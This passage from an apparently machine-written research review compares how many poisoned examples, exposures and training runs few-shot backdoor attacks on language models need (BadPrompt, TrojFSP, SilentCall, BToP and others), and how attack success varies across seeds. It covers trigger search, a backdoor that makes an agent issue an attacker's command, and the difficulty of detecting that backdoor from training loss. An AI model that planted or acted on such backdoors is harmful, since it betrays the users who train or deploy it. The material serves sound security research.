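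Perez and colleagues' main recommendation is to count validation examples toward the number a method uses. By that count, Gao and colleagues' protocol uses 64 examples for a two-class task, not 32. The same accounting would apply to anyone who tunes an attack on labelled data. Perez and colleagues also ask researchers to list every setting they considered and to run the final test only once.

Using fixed settings doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Wang and colleagues used no validation set in *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner*, but fixed settings can carry information from earlier experiments on the same tasks. They can also put a method at a disadvantage when it is compared with a tuned one. *Contrastive Learning for Prompt-Based Few-Shot Language Learners* (2022) used one batch size and learning rate throughout, and warns that Gao and colleagues' scores may have an advantage because they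 come from the best of several combinations on the validation set.

### How many runs, and on which examples

Averaging over five splits, as Gao and colleagues did, became a common protocol. The uncertainty in such an average depends on the number of runs n and their standard deviation s. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar{x}\;\pm\;t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where x̄ is the average score and t is a multiplier that shrinks as n grows, from 4.3 for three runs to about 2 for 90. The table applies this to two of the spreads measured on RTE, in percentage points.

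| Number of runs | Interval if s = 2.7 (Mosbach and colleagues' recipe) | Interval if s = 6.9 (Dodge and colleagues' runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±6.7 | ±17.1 |
| 5 | ±3.4 | ±8.6 |
| 20 | ±1.3 | ±3.2 |
| 90 | ±0.6 | ±1.4 |

Even with the more stable recipe, five runs are too few to establish a difference of two or three points between two averages. The confidence intervals are too narrow when a few runs fail completely, because the scores then form two clusters instead of a bell curve.

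With one run on each of five data splits, researchers can't tell whether a bad score came from the examples drawn or from the training. *PERFECT* (2022), a paper on few-shot learning without hand-written prompts, drew five data samples and trained on each with four seeds. It reports the worst of the 20 runs along with the mean and standard deviation, because a user who trains only once may get a result that bad.

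Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021), in *FLEX*, built a benchmark with 90 test episodes, each consisting of a small training set and its own test questions. They were worried by what had happened in image classification, where an earlier re-evaluation had found that the scores of several years' methods overlapped too much to show clear progress, and that none beat a simple, carefully tuned baseline.

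FLEX gives every method the same episodes and publishes the result of each, so researchers can compare methods episode by episode. This removes the variation caused by some training sets being harder than others. FLEX provides no validation data for the test tasks, because few-shot learning is meant for cases where labels are costly. The number of examples per class varies from one to five and can differ between classes, which Bragg and colleagues consider more realistic than a fixed 16 per class. The benchmark therefore gives more precise averages, but for a harder problem than the one in BadPrompt or TrojFSP.

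Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *FewNLU*, object to the five-split protocol on different grounds. (This is not the Zheng of TrojFSP.) They argue that a user with a true few-shot problem has only one labelled set, and that anyone who could draw five would have far more data. They propose randomly splitting that one set into training and validation examples several times and averaging the results.

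They compared this method, Multi-Splits, with cross-validation on 64 labelled examples, using four divisions for each. Multi-Splits trained on 32 examples and kept 32 for validation, while cross-validation trained on 48 and kept 16. The test scores were almost the same, at 79.0 and 78.7. But the validation and test rankings of the settings agreed much more closely with Multi-Splits, with an average rank correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.44. The extra validation examples were at least as useful as extra training examples would have been. Even with Multi-Splits, the correlation was only 0.40 on one of the seven tasks.

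Zheng and colleagues then re-evaluated published methods in this way. The table shows the four methods that used only labelled data and had published scores. All four were used to train ALBERT, a model related to BERT. In WiC, the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and in COPA it picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event.

| Method | RTE: published | RTE: re-evaluated | WiC: published | WiC: re-evaluated | COPA: published | COPA: re-evaluated |
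|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 69.8 | 72.8 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 95.0 | 81.8 |
| ADAPET | 76.5 | 74.3 | 54.4 | 58.1 | 89.0 | 81.8 |
| P-tuning | 76.5 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 55.5 | 87.0 | 85.3 |
| FlipDA | 70.7 | 70.9 | 54.1 | 57.2 | 89.2 | 87.5 |

P-tuning, one of the two methods that BadPrompt attacks, fell from joint first to last on RTE. PET fell from first to joint last on COPA. Zheng and colleagues say that earlier papers generally overestimated scores on RTE and COPA. Their full table, which adds two methods that use unlabelled data, supports this for COPA, where all six scores fell. On RTE, three fell and three rose.

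The new ranking is also uncertain. Zheng and colleagues highlight that ADAPET and P-tuning changed places on COPA, where P-tuning now leads by 3.5 points. But the standard deviations are 4.0 and 3.3, and with four runs each the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so the lead could be due to chance. P-tuning's 13-point fall on RTE is much too large to dismiss as chance. The ranking also depends on the pretrained model. ADAPET's average lead over PET was 3.7 points with ALBERT and only 0.01 with the larger DeBERTa.

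### Equal scores, different answers

Suppose two runs both reach 90% accuracy on a two-class task but make their mistakes on different inputs. The standard deviation of their accuracy is zero, yet they disagree on 20% of the inputs. Mosbach and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of stability in an appendix. Let A be the random training procedure, f_A the model it produces, and 1[f_A(x) = y] a quantity that is 1 when the model classifies input x correctly and 0 otherwise. The usual measure is the variance of the average:

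$$S_{\text{score}}=\mathrm{Var}_A\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\mathbf{1}[f_A(x)=y]\big]\Big]$$

Per-point stability reverses the order and takes the average of the variances:

$$S_{\text{point}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_A\big[\mathbf{1}[f_A(x)=y]\big]\Big]$$

In the first formula, but not the second, an input that one run gets right and another gets wrong can cancel against an input with the opposite pattern.

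*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) retrained a seven-billion-parameter model several times using QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA. For a given training set size, the standard deviation of the score across seeds was only one to four test items in 1,000. But models that differed only in their seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of the 1,000 predictions. Similar scores across seeds therefore don't show that the runs learned the same thing.

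### Seed studies from 2025 and 2026

The same paper contains the closest parallel to the question of how many examples an attack needs. With the original seed, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,600 examples lowered the error score from 0.049 to 0.035. Part of that improvement, between 2,000 and 2,348 examples, was statistically significant by the usual test, which allows for chance in the choice of test items but not in training. A researcher with only this seed would have reported that 600 more examples helped. With three new seeds, the average error stayed between 0.040 and 0.041 at all four sizes tested. From 2,000 to 2,600 examples, the error fell very slightly with two of those seeds and rose with the third.

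Mislabelled training data, which most backdoor attacks use, can make the seed matter more. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama-2 on a classification task after flipping 40% of the labels. Accuracy didn't fall with one seed, fell by 11% with another, and collapsed entirely with a third. In the paper's tests on GPT-2, a much smaller model, choosing the flipped examples for their influence instead of at random lowered accuracy by about seven points, less than the difference between Llama-2's seeds. The Llama-2 result shows only how much three runs on badly labelled data can differ, because flipped labels without a trigger aren't a backdoor and 40% is more than any of the few-shot attacks poisoned.

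On clean data the spread is usually smaller but still large enough to matter. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* reports an accuracy variance of 18.2 on its least stable task, or a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The standard deviation was about 3.5 points on two other tasks.

Other recent results are much steadier. *RoSA* (2026), a paper on a memory-saving training method, reports 81.8%, 82.2% and 81.5% accuracy on commonsense questions over three seeds for Qwen-2.5-3B. It concludes that seeds matter less than the choice of method. That may be true of its main comparisons, but here a single run of the rival method scored 81.6%, within the range of the three seeds. Each figure is also an average over several sets of questions, which tends to smooth out variation on individual sets.

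*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) supports the argument that poor settings cause much of the instability. It compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at recognising unsafe prompts, using 15 seeds for each. At learning rates fixed in advance, the spread across seeds was five times as large for one method as for the other, and on one model ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst fully fine-tuned run. At learning rates selected for the task, every LoRA run scored within a point of the median for full fine-tuning. Choosing better settings is therefore the way to stabilise training, but Perez and colleagues found that 32 examples are too few to choose them.

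The paper also shows that using the same seeds for both methods doesn't always make a comparison more precise. Each seed gave both methods the same starting values and batch order, but seeds that were good for one method tended to be slightly bad for the other, so comparing the runs in pairs reduced precision. FLEX's pairing may work better because it shares whole training sets, and a hard set is more likely to be hard for every method.

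Researchers still treat this instability as an unsolved problem. *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications* (2026) proposes giving less weight to training examples the model already classifies correctly, and reports more stable results than earlier remedies. It states that the method doesn't address instability caused by prompt wording.

Researchers usually run few seeds because of the cost. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons over several seeds are rare for large models because fine-tuning them is expensive, and it uses three seeds itself. This argument is weaker for few-shot attacks on RoBERTa-large. That model is about the same size as the BERT model that Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned 2,100 times, and their datasets were far larger than 32 examples.

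## Which examples count toward the attacker's budget

Published minimums run from two poisoned examples for BadPrompt to 750 for SilentCall. Part of the difference comes from what the papers count. Perez, Kiela and Cho asked few-shot researchers to count validation examples as part of the data a method uses. Attackers also use resources that a count of poisoned examples leaves out, such as clean examples, repeated passes over the data and, in some attacks, a large body of text for corrupting the model before the user downloads it.

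The table compares these requirements for five attacks. The figures for the three few-shot attacks apply to two-class tasks with 16 training examples per class.

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Clean training examples | Validation examples | Parameters that hold the backdoor | Passes over the data | Who chooses the trigger | Criterion of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadPrompt | 2 | 30 | 32 | Whole model and soft prompt | Not reported; probably 20–30 | Attacker, by a search that uses the user's data | Average ASR, no threshold |
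| ProAttack | 4–10 | 22–28 | Used, but number unclear | Whole model | Unclear | Attacker, who writes a template | ASR, no threshold |
| TrojFSP | 8 | 32, half of them at half weight | 32 | One of 20 soft-prompt tokens | Not reported | Attacker, who picks a sentence structure | Average ASR, no threshold |
| Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor | 250 documents | 6–260 billion tokens | None for the attacker | Whole model | 1 | Attacker | Perplexity rises by more than 50 |
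| SilentCall | At least 750 | 795–3,181 | Not reported | LoRA's added parameters | 2 | Attacker, who picks a year | ASR of at least 90% in a single run |

Differences in the success criterion explain little of the gap. On SST-2, TrojFSP reaches an average attack success rate (ASR) of at least 80% with four poisoned examples, 90% with six, and 95% with eight. Raising the criterion from 80% to 95% therefore only doubles the count, while the gap is a factor of 375.

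The effort of adding a poisoned example also depends on the attacker's position. Souly and colleagues' attacker has to plant every document in data that somebody else collects, so each of the 250 takes work. In BadPrompt, TrojFSP and SilentCall, the attacker runs the training, and nobody else needs to see the poisoned data. Pallakonda and colleagues had language models write 9,621 conversations, kept the 9,455 that passed their checks, and made a clean and a poisoned version of each. A few hundred more would have taken little extra work. A malicious training service could likewise add triggered copies of all 16 non-target reviews, or write new ones. BadPrompt's two examples therefore measure how little poison the model needs, not how much the service could add.

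### What comes with BadPrompt's two examples

Cai and colleagues use all 32 of the user's training examples to train a clean model and search for triggers before they poison any. If they then poison two, the other 30 have still helped determine the trigger.

Choosing the settings also takes data. In their appendix, Cai and colleagues list the options they tried for training the clean model: learning rates, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), batch size, number of passes through the data, and how many batches to combine per update. Trying every combination would take 640 training runs. They presumably compared the options on the 32 validation examples, which they also used to set the trigger length and the number of candidates when they tested the attack with parts removed.

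Cai and colleagues also tried one to ten poisoned examples on the two-class datasets and reported the best result for each dataset. They don't say whether they chose it by validation or test score. The main result on SST-2 used four poisoned examples. The claim about two comes from the separate experiment that varied the number of poisoned examples.

BadPrompt uses 64 labelled examples, including those for validation, and the attacker alters two of them. In Cai and colleagues' scenario, the user uploads only a small training set, so a real service would have to take validation examples from that set or find them elsewhere. Every SilentCall run that installed the backdoor used at least 750 poisoned and 795 clean examples, or 1,545 in total. Counting all labelled examples, rather than only the poisoned ones, reduces the gap between the two attacks from 375-fold to about 24-fold.

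### Counting exposures

Training usually goes through a small dataset many times. An exposure is one presentation of a poisoned example to the model during training, so the number of exposures is

$$E = N_p \times P$$

where N_p is the number of poisoned examples and P is the number of passes.

Cai and colleagues don't say how many training passes they used for the backdoored model. They tried 20 and 30 passes for the clean model, and they describe five warm-up passes followed by 20 more for the older attacks. If BadPrompt used a similar schedule, its two poisoned examples produced 40 to 60 exposures in total. SilentCall used two passes, so its 750 poisoned examples produced 1,500 exposures.

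Souly and colleagues suggested a related measure, the number of gradient steps that include poisoned data. BadPrompt's batches contain four examples, so a pass over 32 examples takes eight steps. The two poisoned examples fall into different batches about 90% of the time, so an average of 1.9 steps per pass include poisoned data, or 38 to 57 steps over 20 to 30 passes. SilentCall's usual batches contain 32 examples, and its data includes 750 poisoned examples, so nearly every step includes some. Two passes take about 97 steps with 795 clean examples and 246 with 3,181.

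| What is counted | BadPrompt with 2 poisoned examples | SilentCall with 750 poisoned examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 2 | 750 | 375 |
| All labelled examples | 64 | At least 1,545 | At least 24 |
| Exposures | 40–60 | 1,500 | 25–38 |
| Steps that include poisoned data | 38–57 | 97–246 | 2–6 |

The ratios are rough. BadPrompt's passes are an inference, and the 1,000 or so examples at which SilentCall commonly worked would mean 2,000 exposures.

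Repetition may explain much of the gap, though none of these experiments establishes that it does. The best support is Wan and colleagues' finding that the same 100 poisoned examples worked far better after ten passes than after two. But the extra passes also repeated the clean data and lengthened training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of repeating the poison.

There is also good reason to doubt that exposures are interchangeable, because a model that sees the same two reviews 30 times can memorise them without learning that the trigger works in other reviews. In SilentCall, the model sees the trigger in at least 750 different conversations. BadPrompt's changing blend of triggers adds some variety, but the reviews stay the same.

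The two attacks also teach different behaviors. BadPrompt has to switch a model from one familiar answer to another at a single blank in a sentence of about 20 words, whereas SilentCall has to make a model write a complete command somewhere in a conversation of several turns, while training also rewards it for reproducing everything else the assistant wrote. Pallakonda and colleagues tested models without the backdoor on 1,000 triggered requests, and none issued the command. BadPrompt's trigger search gives it a head start, and SilentCall may need some of its 750 examples to make up for not having one.

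### Corrupting the model before the user trains it

Some attackers use their examples before the user's few-shot training begins. The clearest case is Xu and colleagues' attack, which later papers call BToP. The attacker uses 30,000 sentences to train the model to produce a fixed internal response to a trigger. The user's 16 clean examples per class don't remove that response. They teach the model which label goes with which internal state, so they help determine which label the trigger will produce.

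Cai and colleagues compare BToP with their own attack, BadPrompt, on SST-2. BToP reached 99.9% ASR and 88.9% clean accuracy (CA) with its 30,000 poisoned sentences, while BadPrompt reached 97.1% ASR and 92.0% CA with four poisoned examples. They also cite an attack by Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) that used 20,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean samples, and conclude that BadPrompt needs far fewer samples and far less time.

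BToP and BadPrompt are not directly comparable. BToP's sentences come from Wikitext, a public collection of text, and need no task labels, whereas BadPrompt's four examples come from a particular user's labelled data. BToP's attacker also corrupts the model only once, and that model can then reach everyone who downloads it, while BadPrompt's attacker has to repeat the search and the training for each user. Cai and colleagues attribute part of their saving to the small size of prompt-tuning models, but BadPrompt also retrains all of RoBERTa-large.

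*NOTABLE* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that doesn't require knowing the user's task or template. The attacker trains a pretrained model so that a trigger makes it fill a blank with words such as "yes" or "good". Mei and colleagues use 30 of these words, which they call anchors, for each meaning. They chose five of each 30 by hand and found the rest by a search. Because many templates use words like these as labels, the trigger can work on tasks that the attacker never saw.

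NOTABLE poisoned 10% of two public datasets, one of business reviews and one of reading-comprehension questions. It doesn't report the number of examples or training passes, so its poisoned examples and exposures can't be compared with BadPrompt's. Lower rates also worked on three tasks, with ASR of 81.1% to 98.6% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 93.7% to 100% at 2%.

NOTABLE uses prompts, but its users have plenty of data, with between 2,490 and 10,000 clean examples in the listed training sets. After training on this clean data, BERT and DistilBERT had an attack success rate (ASR) of 90.8% to 100% on six tasks. Unpoisoned models had an ASR of 9% to 19% on five of the tasks, so most of the effect there comes from the backdoor. On the sixth, RTE, their ASR was about 50%, so only half of the 100% can be attributed to the backdoor.

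The strength of a backdoor also depends on which parameters the attacker can change. ASR hardly moved when Mei and colleagues froze the layer that turns words into vectors, but it fell to between 14% and 35% on three tasks when they froze the layers above it, which combine information from different words. The poisoning rate was the same in both tests.

Mei and colleagues also retrained models carrying the two older attacks on clean data, to see how much of each backdoor survived.

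| Attack and user's template | SST-2 | BoolQ | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToP, handwritten template | 98.5% | 80.1% | 93.5% |
| BToP, automatically chosen template | 86.7% | 15.3% | 76.9% |
| BadPrompt, soft prompt | 60.2% | 49.1% | 65.9% |

BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and the Twitter task is to recognise toxic tweets. BToP survived well when the user's template was the kind the attacker had planned for, but sometimes poorly when it wasn't. BadPrompt lost much of its effect. Its remaining ASR may overstate how much of the backdoor survived, since its triggers might change some answers even in a model with no backdoor. These users trained on thousands of examples, and training on only 32 might have erased less of the backdoors.

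BToP therefore uses its 30,000 sentences to plant a backdoor meant to survive the user's own training, and BadPrompt's few examples don't provide such a backdoor. That part of the difference between the two attacks remains however the examples are counted.

### Frozen models and direct edits

Two other attacks train only a soft prompt, without changing the pretrained model: PPT, by Du and colleagues (2022), and PromptAttack, by Shi and colleagues (2022). Zheng and colleagues, who developed TrojFSP, say both need hundreds of samples to reach a high ASR. That count covers the whole training set and doesn't separate poisoned from clean examples.

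Their own tests only partly support this. With 16 examples per class, PPT reached an attack success rate of 90.1% on SST-2 and 92.1% on the five-class SST-5. However, its accuracy on clean inputs from SST-2 was 70.5%, compared with 78.1% for a clean prompt. If PPT needs hundreds of examples, it seems to need them mainly to protect accuracy on clean inputs.

More data doesn't seem to help PromptAttack much either. Zheng and colleagues report an ASR of 50.8% on SST-2 with 16 examples per class and cite 56.8%, only six points higher, with 100 per class, though they don't name the dataset for the second figure. The 50.8% may not indicate a backdoor at all. Zheng and colleagues define ASR over all triggered inputs. If those include reviews that already belong to the target class, a model that ignored the trigger would score about 50% on a balanced two-class task.

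With either attack, the user's examples can weaken the backdoor only if the user retrains the prompt, and someone who has paid for a finished prompt has little reason to do that.

*BadEdit* (Li et al., 2024) changes a model's weights directly and reports using 15 samples. This is a different budget from 15 samples in ordinary training, though the number is close to the few-shot counts, because an edit of selected weights has no obvious equivalent of passes over a dataset.

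### Examples that the user places in the input

"Few-shot" can also refer to in-context learning, in which the user doesn't train the model but writes a few worked examples into the input for it to imitate. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in three models with 1.3 billion to 6 billion parameters and tested them with four worked examples in each input. The attacker fine-tunes the model on clean and triggered examples of one task, with a penalty for moving the parameters far from their original values. This penalty helps the backdoor work with prompt templates that the attacker didn't train on.

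The four examples in "4-shot" belong to the user. The paper doesn't report how many clean or triggered examples the attacker used, so the size of the attack is unknown.

The attack success rate ranged from 2% to 100%, depending on the model and the task. On SST-2, the attack raised it from 31% to 48% for the smallest model, from 4% to 99% for the middle one and from 3% to 100% for the largest. On a task with 14 classes, the rates for the same models were 2%, 9% and 81%.

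A user's few examples can help or hinder the attacker. Kandpal and colleagues found that prompts with higher accuracy also tended to have higher ASR, so a user who tests several prompts on labelled examples and keeps the most accurate is likely to choose one on which the backdoor works well. Putting the trigger into the worked examples while keeping their labels correct lowered ASR, and adding more of these examples lowered it further. They act as counterexamples without any training, but the user would have to know the trigger to write them.

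Further training was more effective. Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model on ordinary text, and report that as few as 500 steps were enough to remove the backdoor, however long the attacker had trained it. The result depended on the text, with ASR falling from 97% to 6%, its level before the attack, after training on books, but only to 13% with web pages and 37% with Wikipedia articles. But NOTABLE survived training on thousands of task examples. The amount of clean data a user has therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a backdoor will last, unless the attack and the kind of training are also known.

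### Which differences between the counts are real

The few-shot attacks differ less in how many examples they need than their headline numbers suggest. BadPrompt, ProAttack and TrojFSP all work within 16 training examples per class, and BadPrompt's best result on SST-2 used four poisoned examples, compared with eight for TrojFSP. A gap of that size could come from the choice of trigger, the success criterion or chance. BadPrompt's four examples and BToP's 30,000 sentences are mostly not comparable as measures of efficiency, because a BadPrompt attacker alters a single user's labelled data, while a BToP attacker uses freely available text to produce a reusable model.

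The gap between BadPrompt and SilentCall shrinks under every alternative count but never disappears. Teaching an agent to write a new command probably takes more poisoned data than changing a film review's label. How much more is unknown, because the two attacks also differ in the number of passes, the model and the trigger search.

An experiment with SilentCall could separate the effect of the number of different examples from that of the number of exposures. The experimenter would start with a mixture that reliably installs the backdoor, perhaps 2,000 poisoned and 3,181 clean examples, and replace the poisoned examples with 200 conversations copied ten times each. The number of exposures, the clean data, the number of training steps and the poisoned share of each batch would stay the same. If the backdoor still worked on new conversations, the floor of 750 would be largely due to training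 for only two passes. If it failed, the model would need a greater variety of examples, and multiplying examples by passes would be misleading. Pallakonda and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter model on their full dataset in about 25 minutes on four graphics processors, so running 20 seeds for each version would be practical.

BadPrompt needs a different test, because its trigger search may account for some of its attack success rate (ASR). The experimenter would run the attack with zero, two and four poisoned examples, once with the searched phrases and once with a fixed meaningless word, using the same number of training steps each time. The ASR with zero poisoned examples would measure how much the search contributes on its own, and any increase from there could be attributed to the poisoned examples.

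## How much attack success changes from seed to seed

Both of these experiments would need many runs, because an attack with the same number of poisoned examples can succeed with one seed and fail with another. When Pallakonda and colleagues trained SilentCall four times on 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 23.1% to 99.7%. In other papers, repeated runs differ by only one or two percentage points. Most of those stable results have an average ASR close to 100%, which leaves little room for variation.

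### Random choices in a backdoor experiment

Any few-shot experiment involves random choices, such as which data to use and in what order. A backdoor experiment also involves choosing which examples to poison and sometimes which trigger to use.

An attacker who poisons two of the 16 reviews in the non-target class can choose from 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. If the attacker draws from all 32 reviews, as Cai and colleagues describe for BadPrompt, there are 496. Five runs cover at most five of these pairs. BadPrompt's trigger is also partly random, because the candidate phrases come from randomly picked words and the component that scores them starts from random values.

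The main papers vary different parts of this. The table includes one new study, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), in which Lelle attacked a classifier meant to catch prompt injections, which are inputs written to hijack a language model.

| Attack or study | Runs per setting | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Trigger | Starting weights and data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
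| BadPrompt | 5 | Vary | Vary | Varies | Probably vary |
| TrojFSP | 5 | Unclear | Unclear | Probably fixed | Unclear |
| SilentCall | 4 near the threshold | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Vary |
| Lelle | 3 | Fixed | Vary | Fixed | Vary |

Souly and colleagues used three seeds for each main configuration. ProAttack's few-shot tables give no measure of spread.

If D is the training data, including the choice of poisoned examples, the total variance has two parts:

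$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{ASR})=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{ASR}\mid D)\big]$$

The first term measures how much the average ASR differs between datasets, and the second measures how much runs on the same dataset differ. SilentCall's four runs use the same data, so they contain only the second kind of variation. BadPrompt has one run on each of five datasets, so the variation between its runs combines both kinds.

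The distinction matters to an attacker because a malicious training service must use the user's 32 examples, but it can train again if a run goes badly by chance.

### Four runs of SilentCall

Pallakonda and colleagues give the final training loss and ASR for each of the four runs:

| Final training loss | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0.2743 | 99.7% |
| 0.2763 | 88.6% |
| 0.2767 | 99.6% |
| 0.2809 | 23.1% |

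The mean ASR is 77.8%, and the standard deviation is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{21.95^2+10.85^2+21.85^2+54.65^2}{3}}=36.8\text{ points}$$

Two runs learned the backdoor almost perfectly, one came close and one mostly failed. The mean and standard deviation describe these results poorly. No run scored within ten points of the mean, and one standard deviation above it is 115%, although a success rate can't exceed 100%. The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean would run from 19% to 136%.

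An installation rate describes such results better, but it depends on the threshold. Pallakonda and colleagues require an ASR of 90%, so only two of the four runs count as successes. A third run reached 88.6%. With 1,000 test prompts, sampling error alone is about two points either way, so a different set of prompts might have put that run above 90%. With a threshold of 85%, three of the four runs would count.

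Pallakonda and colleagues warn that two successes in four runs are compatible with a true installation rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%, and they decline to estimate a rate for any single combination of poisoned and clean examples. Three successes in four runs would give 19% to 99%, a range nearly as wide. The number of successful runs also doesn't rise steadily as they add poisoned examples. They checked the data files, confirmed that every run had finished, and attributed the irregularity to the seeds.

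The failed run can't be due to an unlucky draw of examples, because all four runs used the same ones. It also had 2,000 poisoned examples, more than two and a half times the 750 below which no run succeeded. The seed can therefore decide the outcome over a wide range of poisoned-example counts.

A victim can hardly detect the attack from the training loss. The failed run had the highest loss of the four, but only by 0.004, and it had a one in four chance of ranking highest even if loss were unrelated to failure. A victim who trains only once has no other run to compare with. The loss probably changes so little because it averages over everything the assistant writes, and the unwanted command is a small part of that.

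The same paper reports much smaller spreads for its main models, but there Pallakonda and colleagues varied only the seed used to sample answers from each finished model. With ten seeds and a common setting for randomness in the output, the smaller poisoned model had an ASR of 97.9% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. This is the variation a user would see from one trained model, and it doesn't indicate how often a second training run would produce the backdoor.

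### Small spreads close to 100%

TrojFSP looks far more stable. Zheng and colleagues report five-run averages for 15 pairings of model and dataset, each with a number in brackets that is most likely a standard deviation. For ASR, these numbers range from 0.2 to 3.1.

The largest is for GPT-J on SST-2, at 98.6 (3.1). Five runs of 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% and 93% would give those figures. If the 3.1 is a standard deviation, the real runs can't have been very different, because an average of 98.6% means the five runs fell short of 100% by a total of seven percentage points, and the standard deviation reaches 3.1 only if one run accounts for nearly all of that shortfall.

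A mean and a standard deviation also limit how bad the worst run can be. For a given standard deviation s, the lowest of n runs is furthest from the mean when all the others are equal, which gives

$$x_{\min}\;\geq\;\bar{x}-\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}\,s$$

With five runs, the lowest can be at most 1.79 standard deviations below the mean, so none of TrojFSP's 75 runs fell below 92%, and none failed the way SilentCall's did. Clean accuracy (CA) varied more than ASR, with bracketed numbers between 1.4 and 4.3. But accuracy with clean prompts varied about as much, between 1.3 and 3.9, so most of that variation doesn't come from the backdoor.

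The rule gives similar results for BadPrompt. In their appendix, Cai and colleagues list means and standard deviations over five seeds:

| Dataset | DART: ASR | DART: lowest possible run | P-tuning: ASR | P-tuning: lowest possible run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.1 ± 3.4 | 91% | 99.2 ± 2.0 | 95% |
| MR | 98.2 ± 2.1 | 94% | 98.1 ± 0.2 | 97% |
| CR | 94.6 ± 4.1 | 87% | 95.9 ± 1.9 | 92% |
| SUBJ | 97.3 ± 0.6 | 96% | 97.5 ± 0.2 | 97% |
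| TREC | 89.4 ± 5.7 | 79% | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 99% |

On the four two-class datasets, every run must have reached at least 87%. On TREC with DART, the average is below 90%, so at least one run would have missed SilentCall's threshold.

Some of these figures are unreliable. The spread for P-tuning on SST-2 is 2.0 in one appendix table and 0.0 in another. The ASR for P-tuning on TREC is 90.4% in the main paper and 99.8% in the appendix, a difference many times larger than the standard deviation of 0.4. LWS, an older attack, is listed with an ASR of 9.2 ± 20.6 on TREC, but the total printed beside it implies 79.2.

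Cai and colleagues also measured these spreads after choosing the number of poisoned examples that worked best on each dataset. They give no standard deviations for the experiment with two poisoned examples, but they report average attack success above 97% on MR, CR and SUBJ. Five runs with that average fall short of 100% by less than 15 points in total, so none can be below 85%. If the reported averages are accurate, two poisoned examples worked in all five runs on each of these datasets.

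Lower averages don't rule out large differences between seeds. With four poisoned examples, TrojFSP's attack success on SST-2 averaged 84.9%, which could include one run as low as 24.5%. Zheng and colleagues don't report the spread for this setting, where readers would most need it.

A bad attack can also have a small spread. EP, an older attack, had a standard deviation of zero for both ASR and CA on SUBJ because its models output only the target label, as Cai and colleagues note. BadNet, another older attack, reduced CA by very different amounts from run to run, with a standard deviation of up to 11.1 points, compared with at most 3.1 for BadPrompt.

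### Whether the spread peaks near the threshold

One explanation for these differences is that each run has its own minimum number of poisoned examples, which shifts a little with the seed. With far fewer examples than that, almost every run fails, and with far more, almost every run succeeds. In between, the seed decides. If a run either succeeds with a high ASR h or fails with a low ASR l, and the probability of success is p, the standard deviation across runs is

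$$\sigma=(h-l)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The standard deviation across seeds is largest when half the runs succeed. If the attack success rate is 100% in successful runs and zero in failed ones, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points when half the runs succeed and about 10 points when 99% do.

Lelle provides the best test, because he repeated the attack at every number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA on 546 labelled prompts. The poisoned examples were extra copies of injection prompts, with a trigger added and the label changed to "benign". Every run had 200 training steps, whereas in SilentCall the runs with fewer poisoned examples also got less training. In a first pass with one seed, the ASR was at most 1.7% with ten or fewer poisoned examples and 100% with 25, which suggested a sharp jump.

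Results were less consistent at the numbers in between, each of which was tested with three seeds. Each ASR comes from a whole number of successes out of 60 test prompts, so the individual runs can be worked out from the published mean and standard deviation, although for some rows two sets of runs fit.

| Poisoned examples | Mean ASR | Standard deviation | Runs that fit these figures |
|---|---|---|---|
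| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 | 43%, 25%, 25% |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 | 65%, 38%, 33% |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 | 60%, 60%, 48% or 63%, 55%, 50% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 | 95%, 70%, 53% |
| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 | 100%, 73%, 63% |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 | 87%, 82%, 38% or 98%, 62%, 47% |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 | 93%, 93%, 88% or 95%, 90%, 90% |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 | 100%, 97%, 85% |

(The published figures fit only if Lelle divided by three instead of two when calculating the standard deviations, which makes them about 18% smaller than they would be by the method used for SilentCall above.)

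The spread is largest from 20 to 22 examples and much smaller at 23 and 24, as expected from the explanation. A researcher who ran one seed could have reported an ASR of 100% with 21 poisoned examples or 85% with 24. Between 15 and 23 examples, the mean ASR rises by about 7.6 points per example, so a standard deviation of 15 to 22 points matches the effect of adding or removing two or three poisoned examples. An exact minimum number of examples based on a single seed could easily be wrong by that much.

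The row for 19 examples doesn't fit the pattern, since its mean is in the middle of the range but its spread is small. Three runs give only a very rough estimate of the spread, though. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the one calculated from three runs.

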